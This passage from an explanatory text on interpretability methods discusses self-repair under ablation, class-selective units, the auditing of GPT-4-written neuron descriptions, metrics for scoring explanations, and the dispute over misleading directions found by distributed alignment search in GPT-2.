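They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, which Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout may contribute to self-repair but isn't required for it.

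McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's effect in two ways. The *direct effect* is what a layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The *total effect* is how much that score changes when one ablates the layer and lets all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

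The later layers accounted for the gap. In one example, when the researchers ablated the attention heads of layer 18, those of layer 20 added much more to the answer than before. Some late MLP layers normally lower the score of the top answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. On average, neither change made up for the whole loss.

Heimersheim and Nanda cite the Hydra study's estimate that compensation restores about 0.7 of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a head that directly adds 2.0 to the logit difference would lower it by only 0.6. The head would probably still show up in a sweep, but compensation can hide much more than this, as it does with the name movers.

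Self-repair also makes it harder to tell when a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues' final circuit has 26 heads, and when they replaced all other heads with average values, it kept 87% of the model's logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup heads or the negative heads, which pull the other way, came even closer to the full model, partly because the errors from leaving them out cancelled. To test for missing parts, the researchers removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. The 26-head circuit behaved like the model when the removed heads were chosen at random, but when they were chosen to expose differences, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference of 3.56.

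### Replacement values as doses

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that most of what looks like repair after an ablation isn't a response to damage. In the intact network, some units counteract a signal in proportion to its strength. Removing the signal also removes this counteracting effect, so the remaining score is higher than expected.

In an invented example, one head adds 4 to the logit difference, and a later unit always subtracts 30% of whatever the head adds, so together they contribute 4 − 1.2 = 2.8. Ablating the head takes both contributions to 0, so the logit difference falls by 2.8, although the head's direct effect was 4. The later unit follows the same rule before and after the ablation, even though the smaller drop makes it look as if the unit had repaired 1.2 of the damage.

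To test this, one has to weaken the signal gradually. Let a be a unit's activation on one prompt and a′ its activation on the paired prompt. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and their contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Ahmad and colleagues assign any replacement value v the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

The original activation has a dose of +1, the paired prompt's activation has −1, and the midpoint between them has 0. If the original activation is a = 6 and the paired one is a′ = 2, the midpoint is m = 4 and the difference is Δ = a′ − a = −4. Setting the unit to zero then gives λ = 2 × 4/(−4) = −2, well past the −1 of a full swap. If the average over the dataset is 4.5, average ablation gives +0.25 and removes only part of the signal. For another pair with a = 5.1 and a′ = 4.9, the same average gives −5, because the two activations differ by only 0.2. A value from a random prompt of the same task has a dose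 near +1 or −1, depending on which kind of prompt it comes from.

With any of the standard methods, the dose therefore differs from pair to pair. This follows from algebra and doesn't depend on the theory of self-repair. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for average ablation of two name movers in GPT-2 Small, the typical dose was close to 0 for both, but 40% of pairs fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9.

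Their main experiments used four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal for the right verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to various doses and measured how much another unit contributed to the verdict at each. Between −1 and +1, they fitted a line,

contribution = b + γλ,

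where b is the unit's contribution at dose 0 and γ is the slope. A negative slope means that the contribution rises as the core signal weakens, and they call such units *counterweights*. A neuron in Qwen2.5 7B has b = −1.78 and γ = −1.16 on true statements. According to the line, it contributes −2.94 in the intact model, −1.78 when the core signal is neutral and −0.62 after a full swap. It works against the right verdict throughout. Someone who recorded only the rise of 1.16 after a neutral ablation could easily have called it a backup.

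Of 81 units that the core neurons could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. That ratio can't be generalised, because the researchers had picked units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". They then studied the names task in GPT-2 Small, taking most of their list of heads from the circuit that Wang and colleagues had already found. Of the ten heads in later layers than the two name movers they patched, seven passed their test, all with negative slopes.

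The gradual response supports the claim that backup is a coupling already active in the intact network, since it is good evidence against a simple switch that stays off until the signal has nearly gone. The evidence that the response follows an exact straight line is weaker. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the line at three doses and tested it at two doses in between, where it explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. But joining the neighbouring measurements predicted the new points with about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a curve did better still. They acknowledge this and describe the line as an approximation.

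A negative slope also doesn't show that a unit opposes the answer in the intact model. If b = 1 and γ = −1, the unit contributes 0 in the intact model, 1 at dose 0 and 2 after a full swap. These values lie exactly on the line, but they would also fit a backup that is idle until needed and then steps in gradually. Some units in the study, like the Qwen neuron, do oppose the verdict at full signal, but others were inert there. For the inert units, "standing coupling" and "backup" may be two descriptions of the same behaviour.

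In GPT-2 Small, most of the measured change seems to come from head 10.7, a negative name mover that suppresses names and then has less to suppress. Its slope is −0.89. The seven backup name movers in the test have slopes between −0.004 and −0.127, which add up to −0.32, though contributions of this kind need not add exactly. This fits the counterweight account well for head 10.7, but doesn't show whether the account explains Wang and colleagues' 5%, since they ablated three name movers and Ahmad and colleagues changed only two.

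The results for individual heads are also somewhat fragile. Head 11.10's response was curved but became linear when the researchers held head 10.7 fixed as well. When they left the intact dose out of the fit, two of the later heads no longer passed the test, and one head that the intervention couldn't reach began to pass. The response levels off outside the range from −1 to +1, so the line can't predict the effect of many zero and average ablations.

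Other mechanisms may contribute to self-repair in other settings. Ahmad and colleagues credit Rushing and Nanda with tracing part of self-repair to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its scores. Removing one contribution can make the total smaller, and the rescaling then enlarges what remains. In the true-or-false experiments, this rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that the researchers checked.

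An experimenter who suspects self-repair can measure the later units in the intact network, and then again with the main unit's output scaled by +½, 0, −½ and −1. If a later unit already works against the answer in the intact network, and does so less as the scale falls, it is a counterweight. If it contributes nothing until the signal weakens, it is reasonable to call it a backup. In either case, the experimenter should report the main unit's direct effect alongside the ablation result, so that readers don't mistake a small change in the output for a small role.

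## When a description predicts activation but not effect

In 2018, researchers at DeepMind ablated units in image classifiers that activate on only one kind of image, such as photographs of horses. They found that, on the whole, these units mattered no more to the network than units that respond a little to everything. Later studies qualified that result, but researchers have since found a similar pattern in language models, where a written description can predict a unit's activation fairly well but reveal little about its effect.

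### Units that respond to one class

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network that sorts photographs into ten classes, and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They measured each unit's *class selectivity*,

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

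where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on horses and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit active only on horses scores 1, and a unit equally active on every class scores 0.

They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the loss on test images rose. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was 0.095, where 1 would mean that zeroing a more selective unit always raised the loss more and 0 would mean no relation. Many highly selective units had almost no effect on the loss. In the ten-class network the correlation was −0.428, so zeroing more selective units tended to raise the loss *less*. In the ImageNet network, selective units also mattered no more than others.

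The negative correlation may be misleading because it pools all the layers. Selectivity rose with depth, while ablations did more damage in early layers, and those two facts alone could produce a negative correlation. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, most of the negative relation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation.

A unit that carries a little information about every class has low selectivity, so the index might have missed important units. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with mutual information, which counts information about any number of classes, and got similar results. They warned that studying networks through highly selective units may be misleading. But they tested selectivity only for whole classes and left open whether the result holds for features such as edges or textures.

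### Damage to particular classes

Ablating a unit can barely change a network's overall accuracy but greatly reduce its accuracy on a few classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ablated a unit that responds to beds in AlexNet, which they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Every class had the same number of test images, so a 23-point fall in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 23/365, or 0.06 points. Ablating a waterfall unit cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

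Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much removing it harms overall accuracy, but found that it is a good predictor of the unit's largest effect on any single class. The worst-hit classes matched the units' top-activating images too well for chance to explain, although with 365 classes, some will lose accuracy by chance whenever a unit is removed. The researchers also removed units in groups, choosing at each step the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing ten units this way lowered the class's accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference.

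The two studies therefore agree on the measurements but differ on what counts as importance. Someone who describes a unit as a bed detector should predict that removing it will reduce accuracy on bedrooms and youth hostels, and average accuracy over 365 classes is a poor test of that prediction.

Ablating single units can also understate their importance when several carry the same information. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed how selective the units became during training. They added a term to the loss,

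loss = classification error − α × average selectivity,

so that a negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Penalising it improved the accuracy of one network by more than 2%. In another, they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 at no cost, and almost to zero at a cost of about 2%. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. They also checked that the penalty hadn't simply moved the selectivity from single units to combinations of units.

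This shows that networks can classify images well with few selective units. But a network trained without them may have learned a different solution, so an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity seems to matter for learning in the first epochs (passes through the training data).

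### Descriptions written by GPT-4

Class selectivity works only where a dataset already has classes. For language models, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and described what the neuron responds to. It then used the description alone to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a set of passages. The description's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

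Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited the highest-scoring descriptions. About 1,700 descriptions, or 0.6% of the total, scored at least 0.8, and the researchers drew 300 of those at random. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those tokens fit the description. Over 95% of the test sentences passed a manual check, and the researchers removed the faulty ones.

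*Precision*, the share of strings fitting the description that activated the neuron, averaged 0.64. *Recall*, the share of activating strings that fit the description, averaged 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), averaged 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00, so GPT-4's descriptions contained information about their neurons. But about a third of the strings that fit a description didn't activate its neuron, and half of the strings that activated the neuron didn't fit the description.

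The errors often followed a pattern. A neuron described as "days of the week" also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it tended not to activate on days that didn't follow "on". Another, described as responding to small or minor changes, activated about as strongly on words such as "drastic" and "enormous". Most of the unexpected inputs were unrelated to the description but still formed a coherent group, as one would expect if neurons respond to several unrelated things.

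Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, whereas Bills and colleagues claimed only that a description scoring above 0.8 covers most of what a neuron does near the top of its range, so the audit is arguably too strict. Weak activations probably explain some of the low recall, but they can't explain the low precision, because the precision failures are strings on which the neuron wasn't active at all.

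GPT-4's scores also didn't predict which of the 300 descriptions were more accurate (the correlation between score and F1 was −0.1). A researcher choosing among the best-scoring descriptions therefore can't use the score to pick the reliable ones. A description scoring 0.9 may still be better than one scoring 0.2, since all 300 had scores between 0.8 and 1.

### What ten examples can miss

Huang and colleagues explain how an inaccurate description can get a high score. They report that each score came from ten passages, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top passages all contain "2000", so the description predicts them correctly. The error can show up only if one of the random passages contains "2001".

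If a share p of all passages contain "2001", the probability of that is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p.

If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the probability that a random test sample includes one is about 0.5%. Otherwise, a description that is half wrong can get a perfect score. An even chance of including at least one "2001" would require 693 random passages. If the test examples are instead drawn from the description, half of them contain "2001", so precision is 0.50 and the error is immediately apparent.

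### Patching the neurons that a description picks out

Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the neurons as their descriptions suggest. Their example is the prompt "The year after Y is". If a neuron represents the year, patching its activation from the prompt with Y = 2000 into the prompt with Y = 2023 should change the answer from "2024" to "2001".

They ran two tasks for each of six concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together covered 27% of the descriptions. The tasks included naming a country's capital, converting miles to kilometres and putting verbs in the past tense. For each task they made 256 pairs of prompts and counted how often the patched model gave the other prompt's answer.

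No single neuron changed the model's answers in this way, so the results concern groups of neurons. The researchers ranked the neurons in three ways: at random, by the GPT-4 scores of descriptions that matched the concept, and by how much more strongly they activated on the concept's tokens than on other tokens. They patched various percentages from the top of each ranking. On most tasks, the neurons picked by description did about as well as random ones. Neurons picked by descriptions of numbers did better than random ones but far worse than those picked by activation. In the first layer, patching the top 20% of neurons in the activation ranking produced 80% of the effect of patching the whole layer.

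The best ranking also relied only on observed activations, so these can evidently help find neurons that affect the output. GPT-4's descriptions seem to have lost much of that information. The activation ranking had an advantage, though, because the researchers computed it on the same inputs they used in the test.

A neuron can also fail the test when its description is accurate. The two prompts in a pair contained different examples of the same concept, such as two different numbers. If a neuron responds equally to all numbers, its activation is the same in both prompts and the patch changes nothing, even if the model needs the neuron to recognise that a number is there. The test therefore measures whether a neuron carries *which* number it is, a stronger claim than "responds to numbers". Ablation would be a better test of the weaker claim. This can't be the whole explanation for the poor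 results, though, because the neurons in the activation ranking were tested the same way and did much better.

### Scores that can detect a bad description

A researcher needs a reliable way to tell whether a unit's description is right before testing the unit's effect. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues wrote the scoring methods of 19 earlier studies in a common form. Each method compares two lists of numbers for the same inputs, one with the unit's activations and the other showing where the described concept is present. The methods, which include asking people to judge top-activating images and having GPT-4 predict activations, differ mainly in where the second list comes from and how they compare the two lists.

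Eighteen metrics were tested with two checks. The *missing-labels* check starts from the correct concept and deletes half its labels at random, like describing a unit for cats as "black cats". The *extra-labels* check adds wrong labels at random until there are twice as many, like describing the unit as "animals". A good metric should give a lower score in both cases. To pass, a metric had to lower the score for more than 90% of units, both in real networks and in simulations.

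The effect is easy to calculate for a hypothetical unit that is active on 100 of a million inputs, about as rarely as a typical sparse-autoencoder feature. With the correct labels, every metric in the table below equals 1.

| Metric | Half the labels missing | 100 wrong labels added | Result in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of active inputs with the label | 0.50 | 1 | Fails extra labels |
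| Precision: share of labelled inputs that are active | 1 | 0.50 | Fails missing labels |
| Accuracy: share of all inputs where label and activity agree | 0.99995 | 0.9999 | Fails both |
| AUC: chance that the labels rank an active input above an inactive one, with ties counting half | 0.75 | 0.99995 | Fails extra labels |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Passes |
| Intersection over union: inputs with both label and activity, divided by inputs with either | 0.50 | 0.50 | Passes |
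| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | Passes |

Accuracy and AUC fail because the unit is almost always inactive. A hundred wrong labels barely affect the score when the description correctly predicts no activation on the other 999,900 inputs. Cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve also passed both checks. Some popular metrics failed, including the difference between a unit's average activation with and without the concept, which favours descriptions that are too narrow. Showing people only top-activating examples amounts to measuring recall, so it can't distinguish "cats" from "animals".

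Correlation passes the test only when the inputs are a fair sample. When Oikarinen and colleagues took half the inputs from the top of the unit's range and half at random, as Bills and colleagues did, adding wrong labels lowered the score for only 60% of real units. This is the "2001" problem again, and Oikarinen and colleagues cite it to explain Huang and colleagues' results.

A second test used units whose correct description was already known, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and checked whether each metric ranked the right description above wrong ones. Ordinary correlation did best, scoring 0.88, where 1 is perfect, but it scored only 0.66 with the mixed sample.

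Passing the checks is a minimum requirement, and Oikarinen and colleagues apply it only to descriptions of what activates a unit. The music unit with an outgoing weight of 0 would score 1 on every metric in the table.

### Changing the input

Two methods from 2026 test descriptions of image units by generating new images. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a program sorts a unit's 20 most activating images into clusters and proposes concepts for each cluster. An image generator makes pictures of each concept. The *activation rate* is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of real photographs do. For one unit in ResNet-18, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" only 0.26, although both descriptions came from the unit's top images.

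On ResNet-50, the method's descriptions had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. But Ji and colleagues discard concepts with below-average rates before calculating this average, which automatically raises it. Without that step, the average was 73%. The activation rate also measures precision, so it has the same weakness. If a unit responds to all cats, pictures of black cats will activate it every time, even though "black cats" is too narrow a description.

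*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses generated pictures to search for better descriptions of a unit. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. The language model then uses the scores so far to propose another concept, usually for ten rounds. For one unit, the search started with labels such as "pool table" and ended with "weightlifting". On average, a quarter of the winning descriptions weren't in the starting vocabulary.

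On a benchmark of generated pictures, LINE had an average AUC of 0.95, and the next best method had 0.84. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of score doesn't pass all of Oikarinen and colleagues' checks and that LINE might benefit from using the same image generator as the benchmark. They therefore also measured the correlation between a unit's activations on real photographs and another model's estimate of how well each photograph fits the description. LINE still came first, but its average correlation was only 0.047. Errors in the estimates may partly explain why it was so low. But a description can name something that reliably activates a unit and still miss most of what activates it in ordinary photographs.

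They also removed objects from photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the unit with that description almost to zero. These are individual examples, and the editing sometimes failed or left artefacts, so if activation doesn't fall much, the cause could be a wrong description or a bad edit. Removing a different object of similar size would be a useful control, like the random patches in Hesse and colleagues' experiments.

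Ji and colleagues rightly call their test an intervention, but what it changes is the *input*. It can show that curly coats cause a unit to activate, which is stronger evidence than a pattern in the images that activate it most, but it can't show what the activation does. Removing the volcano from the image will probably change the classifier's answer too, but the edit affects thousands of units at once, and any of them could be responsible.

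To find out what a unit does, the experimenter has to change the unit and keep the picture the same. In another example from Ji and colleagues, ablating a ResNet-50 unit that responds mainly to cats' eyes mostly reduced accuracy on kinds of cat. That result, together with the pictures that activate the unit, supports a claim about both what the unit detects and what the network uses it for.

### Describing a unit by its effect

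A description can also be based on a neuron's effect on the output. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a neuron that activates on "Nobel Peace" and raises the score of "Prize". "Responds to the phrase *Nobel Peace*" correctly describes what activates the neuron, while "makes *Prize* more likely" correctly describes its effect. A researcher could find the second description by raising the neuron's activation and listing the tokens whose scores rise most.

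The difference matters for steering because someone who relied on the first description and turned up this neuron to get more text about peace would probably get more mentions of prizes. Similarly, a sparse-autoencoder feature can respond to a concept without steering the model towards it, and a feature that does steer towards the concept may activate on quite different text.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, argue that descriptions meant for steering should be based on the output. They propose two methods for writing such descriptions and test how well the descriptions predict both which inputs activate a unit and how the unit affects the output. Combining the two new methods with the usual one, based on top-activating examples, worked best on both tests. The output-based descriptions were often more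 abstract versions of the input-based ones, and sometimes the two together suggested a meaning that neither suggested alone.

Output-based descriptions need their own checks. Forcing a unit far above its normal range may push the text towards a topic, even if the unit does little at its usual activations. Random units in the same layer may also produce striking lists of tokens.

### Combining the two results

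A researcher who has tested both the description and the effect can use the table below. A description is right if it predicts activation well on new inputs, including near misses, under a metric that passes both label checks. An effect is present if changing the unit shifts the predicted output in the predicted direction, and by more than changing comparable units in the same layer.

| Description | Effect | What to conclude | What to do next |
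|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Present | The unit detects the concept, and the network uses the unit on inputs like those tested. The bed unit is an example. | Check that unrelated outputs change much less, and repeat the test on new inputs. |
| Right | Absent | The unit encodes the concept, but there is no evidence that the network uses it for this output. The music unit is an example. | Look at individual classes or prompts, then ablate similar units together in case others carry the same information or compensate for the loss. |
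| Wrong | Present | The network uses the unit, but the description doesn't explain why. | Keep the unit and write a new description, starting from the inputs on which changing it has the largest effect. |
| Wrong | Absent | Neither the description nor the predicted effect has support. | Drop both claims. The unit may still matter for another task, so don't call it useless. |

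## When a successful patch points to the wrong place

A patch along a single direction can change a model's answer exactly as a researcher predicted, even though the model doesn't normally use that direction. For the patch to work, the direction must differ between the prompts and affect the output, but these two properties can come from unrelated parts of the direction. Makelov and colleagues showed this in a network with three units and then in GPT-2, and their paper started a dispute about what a successful patch shows.

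### Searching for a direction

Patching from prompt A into prompt B along a direction v of length 1 adds (p_A − p_B)v, the difference between its two activations times v. To patch several directions at once, the experimenter makes them the columns of a matrix V, with each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The patched activation is then

act_B + VVᵀ(act_A − act_B).

Multiplying by VVᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions.

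A layer with thousands of neurons has far too many directions to try one by one. *Distributed alignment search*, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds one by training. The researcher first proposes an algorithm the model might follow. For the names task, it could be "work out whether the repeated name came first or second, then output the other name". The algorithm has an internal variable, the position of the repeated name, and it predicts how the answer should change if that variable took its value from another prompt. The search keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts v until patching along it produces those answers. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the quantity to minimise as

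−(1/N) Σ log p(cᵢ | xᵢ, ĥᵢ),

where xᵢ is a prompt, ĥᵢ its patched activation and cᵢ the answer the algorithm predicts. The researcher then measures *interchange accuracy*, the share of new prompt pairs on which the patched model gives the predicted answer. The formula rewards any direction whose patch has the right effect, whether or not the unpatched model relies on it.

### A network with three units

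In Makelov and colleagues' example, a network multiplies a number x by the weights (1, 0, 1) to give three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x. The first unit varies with the input but is causally disconnected from the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, since it is 0 for every input. The third carries x to the output.

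Suppose the network receives x = 1, and the experimenter patches in values from a run with x = 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The mix is the direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). Its activation is 5/√2 on one input and 1/√2 on the other, a difference of 4/√2. Adding 4/√2 times v raises the first two units by 2 each, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. For any two inputs x and x′, patching the mix from x′ into the run on x gives the units ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output x′. Patching the mix therefore has the same effect on the output as patching the third unit, although it leaves that unit unchanged.

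The disconnected unit differs between the two inputs, and the dormant unit affects the output. If a direction lies in the plane of these two units, at an angle α to the disconnected one, patching along it changes the dormant unit in proportion to cos α × sin α. This is largest at 45 degrees, so a search for the strongest effect will favour an equal mix of the two units.

Patching part of a component can even have more effect than patching all of it. If the first two units form a component and the third bypasses it, patching the whole component gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, because it replaces the dormant unit's 0 with another 0. Patching only the mix changes the output because it sets the dormant unit to 2, a value it never takes without patching.

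### The same pattern in GPT-2

MLP layers in a transformer have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations, or three quarters, have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues studied the layer 8 MLP in the names task. This MLP lies between the heads that pass on the position of the repeated name and the name movers that use that position. The information can bypass the MLP through the residual stream, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for the MLP. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in the MLP's activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on names, objects, places and a sentence template that they had not used in training. The table shows the effects as fractional logit difference decreases.

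| What they patched | Decrease, layer 8 MLP | Wrong name predicted | Decrease, residual stream | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

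The MLP direction loses about 70% of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the model. The three-unit network showed the same pattern. The residual-stream direction keeps about 90% of its effect, and patching the whole stream also works.

Between them, later components can read every part of the residual stream, so "disconnected" has a looser meaning there. Makelov and colleagues therefore removed the part of the direction that the three name movers can't use to compute where they attend. Two other results supported this direction. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The only attention heads that wrote different values to it for the two name orders were those already known to pass on the position.

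Patching 100 directions instead of one raised the decrease to 62%, but it fell to 17% when the researchers patched the connected and disconnected parts separately. This result doesn't support the objection that one direction is too few because the MLP holds the information in many dimensions. The researchers also trained a direction on a version of the MLP with random weights, adding to the real MLP's output only the change caused by the patch. This direction had an even stronger effect than the original. A random MLP hasn't learned anything about names, so the existence of such a direction depends mainly on the MLP's place between two components that communicate.

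Makelov and colleagues therefore expect similar directions in many MLPs that lie between communicating components. Such an MLP receives the information being communicated, and its activations preserve enough of it to differ between prompts along a disconnected direction. The output weights can produce almost any change in the residual stream, so there is also a direction with the desired effect. The researchers support this argument with measurements but demonstrate the problem on only two tasks.

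The second task was recalling facts, in GPT-2 XL. Patching along directions in MLP layers could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared when the disconnected part of those directions was removed. Each such patch also corresponds to a small permanent edit of the layer's output weights that has the same effect at the patched token. This may explain an earlier finding that people can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't seem to store it. A successful edit therefore isn't evidence of where the fact was stored.

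### A check for MLP directions

The comparison in the table can be repeated for any direction v in an MLP's activations, after the non-linearity. If W is the matrix of the layer's output weights and W⁺ is its pseudoinverse, then W⁺Wv is the part of v that can affect the layer's output, and v − W⁺Wv is the disconnected part. The steps are:

1. Patch along v on prompts with new names and wording, and record both the change in logit difference and the interchange accuracy.
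2. Rescale W⁺Wv to length 1 and patch along it on the same prompts.
3. Patch the layer's whole activation.
4. Run the model without a patch and plot the activations along each part of v, coloured by the property of interest.

If the connected part keeps most of the effect, that is evidence against the illusion. The researcher shouldn't claim that the model normally uses v if the connected part's effect is much smaller, the whole-layer patch does little, and only the disconnected part clearly distinguishes the prompts. Makelov and colleagues recommend running the search in the residual stream where possible, because every update at that token passes through it.

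### The reply from the method's developers

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part and can fail the check.

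Their example is the third unit of the small network, the direction (0, 0, 1). A change to the units has no effect on the output if twice the change in the second unit plus the change in the third equals 0. Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that has no effect leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector from x = 5 into x = 1 moves the output by only 20% of the intended change, to 1.8. The direction that everyone considers correct therefore seems to be an illusion.

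This result depends on leaving the vector at a length of about 0.45, although the patching formula requires a length of 1. Rescaling it brings the output to 5 and restores the whole effect. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss. Rescaling doesn't make the check work in this network, though. The misleading mix keeps 40% of its effect without rescaling and 100% with it, so neither version of the check identifies it as misleading. The network's output is one number and depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), so the connected part of every direction lies along that line.

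GPT-2's MLP output has 768 numbers, so the check can distinguish directions there. According to Wu and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues' code rescaled the parts, so a shorter vector doesn't explain the fall from 46.7% to 13.5%. A researcher should still look at how much of the effect depends on the disconnected part, because having one doesn't by itself make a direction misleading.

Wu and colleagues also object to the evaluation. They would consider an interchange accuracy of 4.2% a failure to find anything, since their own studies often reach much higher values, such as 85%. They add that a fractional decrease can look large when the model's output has barely changed. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the fractional decrease is about 50%.

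That example doesn't describe a typical prompt in the names task. At the average logit difference, a decrease of 46.7% lowers the odds from about 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues also point out that several heads share this job, so patching one component alone would rarely change the answer. But a researcher who required high interchange accuracy would have rejected the MLP direction. High accuracy isn't a complete safeguard, since the misleading mix in the three-unit network scores 100%.

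The criticism of the fact-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues note that this can match the model to a trivial algorithm that always returns the other prompt's answer, and that the direction probably wouldn't work for other facts. The experiment shows that misleading directions exist in these layers, but it gives little evidence of how often a search with many training facts and separate test facts would find one.

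Wu and colleagues reran the names task and got results close to the originals. One direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reached an interchange accuracy of about 70%, while one in the MLP's activations reached 4%. The layer's attention output reached 48%, which suggests that the position information enters the stream mainly through that output. The two teams therefore agree on where GPT-2 handles the name position but disagree about how to describe the MLP direction.

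### Rotating the three-unit network

Makelov and colleagues concede that their small network can't show which direction is the true carrier, because its hidden units are only one way of describing its activations. Three other directions at right angles to one another could describe the same activations.

| New unit | Activation on input x | Output weight | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71x | 1.41 | Carries x |
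| (−1, 1, −2)/√6 | −1.22x | 0 | Disconnected |
| (−1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | 1.73 | Dormant |

The network still outputs x, but the misleading mix now carries x to the output, and the original third unit has become a mix of a disconnected unit and a dormant one. The network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either description.

Wu and colleagues describe the same fact as a calculation of x − x + x. One copy of x cancels another, and a third reaches the output. Replacing the first copy with x′ gives x′ − x + x = x′, and replacing the last gives x − x + x′ = x′. On this view, both directions do represent x.

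The layer 8 MLP might likewise contain two signals about name position that normally cancel, and the patch might change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, and some attention heads in GPT-2 counteract others. They consider it unlikely because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly, and because the same kind of direction appears when the MLP's weights are random. They also argue that a rotation like the one in the table would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of other components, which seem to have different functions.

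These are good reasons to doubt that GPT-2 uses the MLP direction for the names task, but they depend on accepting heads and MLPs as the right parts to study. Researchers can still use the direction to push the model towards the other name, as long as they don't present it as the model's normal mechanism.

### Many explanations of one small network

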